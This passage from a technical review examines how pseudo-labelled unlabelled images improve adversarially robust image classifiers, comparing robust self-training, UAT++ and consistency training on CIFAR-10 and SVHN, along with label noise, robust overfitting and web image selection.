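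$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big)}_{\text{classification}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)}_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The TRADES loss separates the same two kinds of failure. The right-hand side can be larger than the true risk because an image that is both misclassified and unstable counts twice.

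Only the classification part needs labels, and the smoothness part is the larger one for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

Because ℓ jumps between 0 and 1, it has no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute. Uesato and colleagues propose two substitutes and combine them, under the name *unsupervised adversarial training* (UAT).

With *online targets*, the target for each image is the network's own current prediction:

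$$L_{\mathrm{OT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant. Each update therefore moves the prediction on the attacked image towards the prediction on the clean image, not the reverse. This target changes as the network learns. The method is a form of *consistency training*, which penalises unstable predictions without assigning a label.

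On the clean image, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient attack that starts there makes no progress. A random starting point avoids this, but Uesato and colleagues got better results by attacking the network's top class as if it were the true label.

With *fixed targets*, an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images supplies a pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ that never changes:

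$$L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x)\mid x'\big)$$

This method is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with pseudo-labels instead of true labels. Given enough unlabelled images, it should produce a model that matches the labeller's predictions on clean images and keeps them stable under small perturbations.

The combined method, UAT++, minimises $L_{\mathrm{FT}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{OT}}$ with λ = 5 over labelled and unlabelled images together, using true labels where they exist. To save computation, it searches for an attacked image once and uses the result in both terms.

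Robust self-training is closer to this combination than to fixed targets alone, because the TRADES loss already contains a stability term that compares the network with itself. As Carmon and colleagues point out, the two methods follow the same procedure with different robust losses:

| Method | Use of the pseudo-label | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Online targets | None | Yes |
| Fixed targets | On the attacked image | No |
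| UAT++ | On the attacked image | Yes |
| Robust self-training | On the clean image | Yes |

The two groups' best CIFAR-10 models had accuracies within about a point of each other under the same attack, and the robust self-training model's clean accuracy was about 3 points higher. The models also differed in network size, batch size and choice of extra images, so the comparison doesn't show which loss is better.

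### Should the label be fixed?

Carmon and colleagues ran consistency training on the same 500,000 images. Its objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\beta\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\mathrm{reg}}(\theta,\tilde x_i)+\lambda_{\mathrm{ent}}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} h\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x_i)\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the stability term of TRADES and h is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{ent}}=0$, the only difference from robust self-training is the missing term $-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)$, which trains the network to give each extra image its pseudo-label. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test of what the pseudo-labels are worth.

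| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 84.9% | 55.4% | 65% |
| Consistency training | 83.2% | 56.5% | 68% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 70% |

(The TRADES row is the published model, whose network is slightly deeper than the other two.)

Consistency training gained only 1.1 points of robust accuracy from half a million images, while robust self-training gained 7.1. Most of the difference comes from clean accuracy. If the consistency-trained network had classified 89.7% of clean images correctly, and the attack had still fooled it on the same share of those, its robust accuracy would have been about 61%, closing more than four of the six points. So the pseudo-labels helped mainly with the classification part of the risk, even though the argument for unlabelled data is based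 on the smoothness part.

Carmon and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The pseudo-labels are quite accurate, so they give the network good direct guidance. A robust network also never reaches high clean accuracy, so its own predictions make poor targets. Both explanations fit the table and make much the same point, that a labeller with 96% accuracy provides better targets than a network with 83%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the labels' accuracy from the effect of keeping them fixed throughout training.

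*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) similarly describes robust self-training as training a model to imitate the ordinary classifier on more of the data distribution while also training it for robustness. In a regression problem, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, the method had lower robust test error than either ordinary or robust training on the labelled data alone.

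Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of target with far fewer labels: 4,000 on CIFAR-10 with up to 32,000 unlabelled images, and 1,000 on SVHN with up to 60,000. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 2.6/255 on SVHN. With all the unlabelled images, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was as follows:

| Training on the unlabelled images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 66.0% |
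| Online targets, one-step attack | about 39% | about 81% |
| Online targets, ten-step attack | about 45% | about 83% |
| UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |

Fixed targets were clearly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and about equal to them on SVHN. Combining the two worked best on both datasets. With few unlabelled images, fixed and online targets performed similarly.

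Carmon and colleagues' second explanation could account for the difference between the datasets. In their SVHN experiments, the ordinary labeller had 96.6% clean accuracy and a robust network trained on the same labelled images had 94.7%, a gap of about 2 points, compared with 11 on CIFAR-10. When a robust network predicts labels nearly as well as the labeller, keeping the labels fixed should make little difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because Uesato and colleagues used far fewer labels.

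The combination may work better because it overfits less. With fixed targets alone, the network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images, while both methods with an online term stayed below 80% under the same schedule. The online term therefore seems to limit memorisation, although Uesato and colleagues did not test whether this explains the combination's advantage.

The table also shows that online targets depend on a strong attack during training. The one-step version is adapted from virtual adversarial training, and replacing that step with ten steps of PGD added 6.4 points on CIFAR-10. But Carmon and colleagues also used ten steps, so a weak attack can't explain their poor result for consistency training.

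Consistency training can also fail completely, because a network that gives every class the same probability on every unlabelled image is perfectly stable. Uesato and colleagues observed this collapse when they used neither a frozen copy of the weights nor fixed targets, and test accuracy stayed close to random even on clean images. Most of Carmon and colleagues' networks had no frozen copy, but they did not collapse, and adding one made no difference. Uesato and colleagues caution that some of their observations may be specific to their training set-up.

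The entropy penalty is meant to prevent such a collapse by rewarding confident predictions. In ordinary semi-supervised learning, combining it with consistency training works very well, but in Carmon and colleagues' robust training it did harm. They varied it on a smaller network, which had 52.1% robust accuracy without any extra images:

| Entropy weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{ent}}$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
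|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.1 | 77.9% | 52.9% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 43.4% |
| 3.0 | 19.1% | 15.4% |

They don't explain the decline. One plausible reason is that a network can keep the penalty low by being confidently wrong, and without pseudo-labels nothing in the loss on the extra images corrects the error. The fall in clean accuracy is consistent with this explanation.

### A version with a guarantee

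All the robust accuracies so far are results against particular attacks. Carmon and colleagues also built a version of robust self-training whose robustness can be proved. It keeps the same pseudo-labels and the same weights w and β, but replaces the attack in the stability term with random noise:

$$L_{\mathrm{stab}}(\theta,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

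The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is about eight times the usual budget of 8/255, so the noise is plainly visible. This method is called *stability training*. It doesn't search for the worst change, so each step takes much less computation than a step of adversarial training.

The guarantee comes from *randomised smoothing* at test time. Instead of classifying the image once, the smoothed classifier adds fresh noise many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote is stable. If a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies receives the winning class, no change to the image with ℓ2 length below

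$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Shifting the image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only by a limited amount, whatever the network does. For σ = 0.25, a 96% majority certifies a radius of about 0.44.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Carmon and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each image and used the results to calculate a lower bound on p that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 19 hours on two GPUs.

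Adding the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 to 5 points, depending on the radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, which also covers every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. Longer training without the extra images did not improve the baseline. On SVHN, certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 65.0% to 69.7%, close to the 70.0% reached with true labels.

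These certified figures are close to the 62.5% from adversarial training, but for a perturbation budget a quarter of the size. They matter because a weak attack cannot have inflated them. They also support fixed labels, since self-training improved certified accuracy much more than consistency training did and was ahead at every radius and entropy weight.

### Later changes to the labelling step

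When adversarial training uses fixed targets, a wrong pseudo-label can both misdirect the attack and teach the network the wrong class. Misdirecting the attack seems to matter little. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies networks that have labels for one kind of image and must classify another kind without labels. Attacks built from pseudo-labels during training gave almost the same robustness as attacks built from the true labels. Most later work has therefore tried to improve the labels as training targets.

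In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) objected that the labeller in robust self-training learns nothing from the unlabelled images. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, only about 73% of its pseudo-labels were correct, and more unlabelled images did not improve them. A simple remedy is to repeatedly add the images on which the labeller is most confident to its training set, retrain it and label again. This produced better labels, but a confident mistake stays in the training set and later rounds reinforce it.

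They therefore trained two labellers together. Both learn from the labelled images, in different orders, and a penalty on disagreement pushes them towards the same answers on the unlabelled ones. Each can then correct some of the other's mistakes. But after about 350 passes through the data, the two had become practically the same network and could no longer correct each other. To keep them different, Zhang, Han and colleagues also trained each network on adversarial examples made against the other, so that the two would not share the same weaknesses. One of the pair then labels all the images, and adversarial training proceeds as before.

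This raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, and from about 82% to around 90% on SVHN with 1,000 labels. Clean and robust accuracy improved on both datasets. The benefit would probably be smaller with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, since one ordinary labeller already reaches 96% with that many.

SNORD, the method of *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, changes the labelling step in three ways:

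- The labeller comes from a modern semi-supervised method such as FixMatch, which also learns from the unlabelled images.
- Part of each target is *soft*, meaning the labeller's full list of probabilities instead of its top class. The rest is a single class drawn at random from that list. If the labeller gives an image 70% for cat and 30% for dog, the draw is "dog" about three times in ten.
- The labeller keeps learning while the robust network trains, so the targets change over time.

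An experiment with 450 labels on CIFAR-10 added these changes step by step:

| Labelling step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labeller | 55.6% | 31.7% |
| Semi-supervised labeller | 79.9% | 48.7% |
| ... with partly soft, sampled targets | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ... with targets that change over time | 81.6% | 48.3% |
| ... with both | 80.6% | 49.5% |

The better labeller accounts for 17 of the 18 points gained. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With 5% of the labels, the better labeller raised robust accuracy from 14.5% to 22.8%, and the other two changes together raised it to 23.4%. Changing the targets during training thus makes little difference once the labeller is good. This suggests that fixed labels beat online targets on CIFAR-10 because they were more accurate, not because they stayed the same.

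The best label softness may depend on the image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) varied softness by class on CIFAR-10, using true labels. Compared with equal softness for all classes, softer labels for easy classes and sharper labels for hard ones made robust accuracy more even across classes and raised the average slightly.

A robust network can also supply the soft labels, an approach called *adversarial distillation*, but a more robust teacher sometimes makes the student less robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces this to training images that the student cannot learn through general patterns. In a mathematical analysis of a two-layer network, a teacher that is confident about these images, rather than uncertain, makes the student memorise their noise, which eventually outweighs what else it has learned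 and causes robust overfitting. In experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty about such images was also a good predictor of the student's robustness.

Robust self-training gives every extra image a single class with full confidence, even when the labelling model's own confidence was low. If the 2026 analysis carries over to pseudo-labelled images, soft labels should help most on the images that are hardest to learn. SNORD's small gain from partly soft targets is consistent with this, but that experiment did not measure the gain on hard images separately.

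## What the extra images contribute

A pseudo-labelled image adds an input and a guess at its label. Experiments that hide known labels and then restore them can measure how much each contributes to robustness.

### Hiding labels that already exist

Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and hid those of another 32,000 and 60,000 images. Carmon and colleagues kept the 73,000 labels of SVHN's main training set and hid those of its 531,000 extra images. Robust accuracy was as follows:

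| Experiment | Labelled images only | Extra images, labels hidden | Extra images, true labels | Share of the gain kept without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |

The last column is the gain with hidden labels divided by the gain with true labels. Uesato and colleagues give higher figures, 97.6% and 97.9%, but these appear to be ratios of accuracies, such as 54.1 to 55.5, rather than of gains. By that measure, a network that used no extra images would score 59% on CIFAR-10. The lower shares still support their conclusion that most of the benefit comes from the inputs.

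Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiment comes closest to 100%, but it was also the easiest, because SVHN's extra images are simpler than its test images and the labeller got only 1.6% of them wrong. Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment was harder, because a labeller trained on 4,000 images makes many more mistakes. Such a labeller was wrong about 27% of the time in Zhang, Han and colleagues' experiments.

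Ordinary training on the same SVHN images gives a very different result. The labeller had 96.6% clean accuracy. Adding the images raised accuracy to 97.1% with pseudo-labels and 98.2% with true labels, so pseudo-labels gave only about a third of the gain from true labels. This is probably because an ordinary network can learn little from a labeller no better than itself. A robust network starts out less accurate than the labeller and much less stable, so it has more to gain.

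The share also depends on the training method. Zhai and colleagues penalised unstable predictions on CIFAR-10 without using pseudo-labels, and recovered only 5 of 12.5 points, or 40%. Some extra images are also more useful than others. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* reports that, on SVHN with true labels, a selected tenth of the extra images gave about the same robust accuracy as all of them.

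Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels from 2,000 to 32,000. They trained the labeller on only the labelled images and added the other CIFAR-10 images to their 500,000 web images, which kept the total number of images the same. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy roughly matched that of the best network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images, though they describe it as higher in one place and comparable in another. With 2,000 labels, it was about 2 points lower.

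More labels still helped in this experiment, as using all 50,000 gave 62.5%, about 7 points more than using 8,000. The 8,000-label result also relied on more than 8,000 labels, because the classifier that selected the web images was trained on all 50,000.

### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

The Gaussian model did not settle whether systematic labelling errors, such as regularly mistaking cats for dogs, would ruin self-training. Uesato and colleagues tested this by varying the quality of the pseudo-labels. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to train labellers and a separate 20,000 to train the robust network. In the second set, 4,000 images kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels.

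To produce systematic errors, they trained the labeller on 500 to 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% to 7%. To produce random errors, they replaced some true labels with randomly chosen wrong ones.

| Kind of error | Error rates with little effect on robust accuracy | Gain over training without unlabelled images, with about half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% to 20% | 8.0 points |
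| The labeller's own mistakes | 7% to 23% | 6.3 points |

Systematic errors were therefore slightly more harmful than random ones. Random errors are easier to overcome because they are split among the wrong classes. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine classes, each wrong class gets under 6% of the labels, while the true class still gets 50%. The 4,000 true labels probably also limited the damage in both cases.

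Random errors also did little harm to ordinary training, but the labeller's own mistakes did much more. Each additional percentage point of the labeller's mistakes lowered clean accuracy by about 0.78 points, or roughly 32 points over the range from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy fell much more slowly, and by less than 10 points even with half the labels randomly wrong. The comparison somewhat favours robust training, since robust accuracy starts much lower and has less room to fall.

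Other work suggests that this tolerance depends partly on the network not memorising the wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that ordinary networks become more vulnerable to attack if they train long enough to fit noisy labels, whereas adversarial training and TRADES leave some of those labels unfitted. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy labels, and PGD adversarial training failed to converge at 80% noise.

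Findings conflict on which kind of label error does more harm. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that naturally occurring label errors damage robustness less than uniformly random ones, while Uesato and colleagues found the opposite. The 2022 paper is mainly about networks that fit every training label, so which kind is worse may depend on how much the network memorises.

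### Smoother predictions or better classification?

Uesato and colleagues believe that the extra images mainly improve smoothness, meaning how stable predictions are under small changes to an image. A picture of a dog mislabelled "cat" can still teach the network not to change its answer when the pixels shift slightly. This would explain why robust training tolerates so many wrong labels.

Carmon and colleagues' results allow a test of this explanation. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive the attack, and on SVHN the two factors were:

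| Training images | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| ... with 531,000 more, labels hidden | 97.1% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| ... with 531,000 more, true labels | 97.5% | 88.6% | 86.4% |

Adding the extra images with their labels hidden raised robust accuracy by nearly 11 points, from 75.3%. The improvement in clean accuracy alone would have raised it to 77.2%, and greater stability accounted for the other 9 points. Restoring the true labels improved clean accuracy slightly and left stability unchanged, as the smoothness explanation predicts.

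It fits CIFAR-10 less well. Robust self-training raised robust accuracy there from 55.4% to 62.5%, and by the same calculation, about 3 of the 7 points came from better clean accuracy. Clean accuracy started at 84.9% on CIFAR-10, so it had more room to improve.

This calculation doesn't show which image features the network has learned to use. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) criticises earlier semi-supervised methods for pursuing overall robustness without examining how unlabelled images could help a network learn robust features.

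### Robust overfitting and the fair baseline

Some of the added stability comes from avoiding robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found it on every dataset they tried. By the end of training, robust error was above its lowest value by 6.6 points on SVHN, 8.2 on CIFAR-10, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. The perturbation budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the others. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the overfitting. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted.

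Carmon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained without extra images, with robust accuracy declining towards the end while clean accuracy slowly improved. The decline disappeared when they added the 500,000 extra images. Their network trained on each extra image only about ten times, so training might have stopped before overfitting began. However, Rice and colleagues trained with the same images until the robust error on training images had levelled off, and they saw no severe overfitting either.

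Their test results fluctuated widely, though. Robust error at the end of training averaged 47.1%, with a spread of 4.3 points, about the same as the 46.9% they got from early stopping without extra images. The best network during the run had an error of 40.2%, so in this experiment the extra images helped only in combination with early stopping. The 40.2% somewhat understates the true error, because they picked that network by its test error, and the lowest of many fluctuating results is likely to be partly luck.

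The measured benefit of the extra images therefore depends on the baseline. Carmon and colleagues trained their own network design without extra images in several ways:

| Network | Robust accuracy | Advantage of the 62.5% reached with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, self-training settings, trained to the end | 50.8% | 11.7 points |
| Same design, TRADES settings, early stopping | 54.1% | 8.4 points |
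| Published TRADES network, slightly deeper | 55.4% | 7.1 points |

The early-stopped network is the fair baseline of the three, because it has the same design and has not lost robustness to overfitting. Rice and colleagues later got a better result from an early-stopped network of this design, also without extra images. They used plain adversarial training, and their network reached 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES. Carmon and colleagues' self-trained network scored 63.1% under an attack of that type, 5.4 points higher.

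In adversarial training, altered copies of the existing images were a poor substitute for new ones. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of distortions. AutoAugment left robust accuracy at about 47%, and Cutout raised it only to 51.2%, less than early stopping achieved. In ordinary training, AutoAugment helped more than the extra images did: it raised clean accuracy from 96.0% to 97.4%, while half a million pseudo-labelled images raised it to 96.4%. Both methods date from 2019 or earlier, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* lists newer forms of augmentation among the remedies for robust overfitting.

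Researchers still disagree about what causes the overfitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to a mismatch between attacked images and their labels. An attacked picture of a cat may look a little less like a cat, but training still labels it "cat" with full confidence, and the network eventually memorises such mismatches. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also points to memorised noise. It found that when test images lost their robustness after the best point in training, the network still classified the unaltered versions correctly. This supports the smoothness explanation, since the network became less stable around these images without losing the ability to classify them.

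*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the training objective. Usually, the attacker maximizes the same loss that training minimizes. The paper proposes having the attacker search directly for inputs that the network misclassifies, and this eliminated robust overfitting without extra data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists several competing explanations, including training dynamics and the limits of what networks can represent.

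If a better training objective can prevent overfitting, extra images are not the only way to prevent it. But the images seem to do more than that. Early stopping also avoids the late decline, yet the self-trained network remained 5 to 8 points ahead.

### Why clean accuracy also improves

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and extra images recover part of the loss. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* argues that the loss results from too little data. On CIFAR-10, ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classify 100% of the clean training images correctly and differ only on test images. The network is evidently flexible enough to fit both clean and attacked images. Accuracy and robustness also seem likely to be compatible at this perturbation budget, since people can recognise the altered images.

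The paper illustrates the problem with a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and their targets lie on a straight line. A robust prediction must stay constant for a short distance around each whole number, so the ideal robust function has steps. With few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line and is nearly right everywhere. Robust training has to fit a flat step at each example, and the resulting curve is badly wrong where there are no examples. With enough examples, the fitted steps match the staircase and the problem disappears. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust training also shrinks as the training set grows.

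*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses linear regression with noiseless targets $x^\top\theta^\star$. When there are fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm.

Suppose there are three weights, the true values of the first two are 1 and 0, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). This example fixes the third weight but gives no information about the first two, so the learner sets both to 0. Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If test inputs have a mean square of 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, this correctly labelled example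 raises the clean error from 1 to 2.5.

Unlabelled inputs help because they show which directions vary most. In this setting, robust self-training picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs stay closest to those of the ordinary model $\theta_{\text{std}}$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RST}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big(\tilde x^\top\theta_{\text{std}} - \tilde x^\top\theta\big)^2$$

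The minimum is over weights that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction throughout each input's perturbation set. Applied to the example, with the added point as the constraint, this rule avoids large changes along the second coordinate:

| Method | First two weights (true values 1 and 0) | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Smallest weights that also fit the extra example | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 |
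| Closest predictions to the ordinary fit | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the self-trained model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's. Its robust error is equal to its clean error, the lowest it could be. Labels with errors, deep networks and a limited supply of images all fall outside the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 self-training reduces the loss of clean accuracy without removing it:

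| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points relative to standard training when neither uses the extra images, and by 4.6 points when both do. Early stopping is unlikely to explain the smaller drop, because clean accuracy tends to keep rising late in training. But it could explain most of the 12.7-point gain in robust accuracy, since Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network reached 57.7% under a similar attack.

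The extra images improved clean accuracy about three times as much with small labelled sets as with large ones. At small perturbation budgets, the self-trained networks even had higher clean accuracy than ordinary networks trained on the same labels. For rotations and shifts of the image, where robust training doesn't reduce clean accuracy, self-training still raised clean accuracy from about 95% to 95.8% and robust accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

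### When more data makes things worse

More data does not always narrow the gap in clean performance. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this for a version of the two-Gaussian model in which no weight may exceed a fixed size. Their loss is $-y\,\theta^\top x$, which rewards large scores for the correct class instead of counting mistakes.

Let μ be the true mean of yx for a single coordinate x, and let m be its average over the training examples. An attacker can reduce the signal by ε, so a robust learner gives the coordinate zero weight unless |m| is larger than ε. Suppose μ is smaller than ε. With few examples, m is noisy and |m| often exceeds ε by chance, usually with m having the right sign, so the coordinate gets a weight that helps on clean inputs. With more examples, m approaches μ and the weight goes to zero. This is correct for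 robustness, because an attacker could reverse the feature, but the learner loses the feature's value on clean inputs. An ordinary learner keeps the feature, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two learners grows with more data.

If ε is smaller than μ, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero. It can start shrinking very late when ε is close to μ. When the noise is twice the size of the signal, Chen and colleagues' bound guarantees that the gap grows for at least the first 5 examples if ε is half of μ, and for at least the first 36 if ε is 99% of μ.

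Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) report in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data always lowers the robust model's clean loss when the attacker is weak and eventually raises it when ε exceeds μ. They also report a middle range, with ε just below μ, where the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. This middle case is doubtful, because under the zero-weight rule above, the clean loss only falls with more data whenever ε is below μ. Min and colleagues also prove that more data can raise the actual error rate in a simple two-dimensional problem with large perturbations, and they find similar effects in simulations of linear regression and support vector machines.

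These results are about clean performance in simple models, so they don't contradict the gains in robust accuracy from extra images. The strong attacker in them can also erase the difference between the classes, whereas people still recognise most photographs altered by 8/255. But some of the useful features in a photograph may be weak enough for an attacker to reverse, and a robust network would have to give those up however much data it had. This may partly explain why the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 review still had lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier.

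## Collecting unlabelled images from the web

The experiments with hidden labels used images that people had already sorted into the right classes. In practice, the extra images have to come from less carefully sorted collections. For CIFAR-10, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was scraped from search engines, and the main work was finding the small part that resembles CIFAR-10.

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007) describe in *Tiny images* how they entered about 75,000 nouns into image search engines and shrank the results to 32-by-32 colour pictures. The collection grew to 79.3 million pictures. People recognise a scene about as well at that size as in a full-sized photograph, so the small pictures seemed enough for research on recognition, and millions of them fit on a disk.

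CIFAR-10 is a small, cleaned subset of this collection. Its labellers kept only ten classes and rejected line drawings and pictures that showed more than one instance of the object. Nobody checked the other pictures. Each comes with the search word used to find it, but this word is a poor label. Carmon and colleagues looked at pictures whose search words also occur in CIFAR-10, and many did not show any of the ten classes.

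### Two ways of selecting images

Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words and trained a network to recognise images that look like CIFAR-10:

1. Take the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and add a million random Tiny Images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10. These million form an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10".
2. Train an 11-way classifier on both. It told CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy.
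3. Remove every Tiny Image that is close to a CIFAR-10 test image, pixel by pixel. This left 65.8 million candidates.
4. Run the classifier on the candidates and keep, for each of the ten classes, the 50,000 images it assigns to that class with the most confidence.

Ranking by confidence matters because relevant images are rare. If the classifier wrongly accepted 6% of the candidates, it would let in about 4 million irrelevant images, eight times the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues wanted in total. Even with ranking, many of the images selected as frogs or deer show neither animal. Carmon and colleagues guess that 90% to 95% of the selected images are relevant. They chose not to tune the selection further, partly because other applications would also have to tolerate some irrelevant data.

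Uesato and colleagues started from the search words:

1. Remove images that resemble a CIFAR-10 test image, using a numerical summary of each picture's layout. This removed about a million.
2. Keep images whose search word is a CIFAR-10 class or a kind of it, such as a breed of dog. About 2 million remained, half of them under "dog" and only about 50,000 under "deer" or "frog".
3. Run an ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier on each image and record the probability it gives to the class that the search word suggests. Discard images below 50%.
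4. Keep the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images per class, which gives sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000. Where a class runs short, repeat some of its images at random.

Both groups had to remove near-copies of test images because CIFAR-10 comes from the same collection. A network that trains on a near-copy of a test image has an unfair advantage on that image. In a first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies, and robust accuracy was 0.5 to 2 points higher. Carmon and colleagues used a much stricter rule. It removed 13.5 million images, most of which cannot have been copies of the 10,000 test images.

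### Results with web images

Carmon and colleagues' network reached 62.5% robust accuracy with its 500,000 web images. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and five random restarts, which they had tuned against this very network. Twenty restarts lowered the figure only to 62.3%. (AutoAttack later put it at 59.5%.)

Uesato and colleagues tested their networks with a 20-step gradient attack and with MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that targets each wrong class separately for every image. All their networks below used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and UAT++, which combines fixed and online targets. The TRADES network is the published one.

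| Extra web images | Network depth | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 steps) | Robust accuracy (MultiTargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 86.8% | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

In a 34-layer network, the best set of web images raised robust accuracy by 5 points under the 20-step attack but by less than 1 point under MultiTargeted. The network was underfitting, meaning its robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so Uesato and colleagues tried deeper ones. Tripling the depth added another 3 points under MultiTargeted. The extra images therefore gave their full benefit only in a network large enough to fit them.

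### Why 500,000 images helped one group and hurt the other

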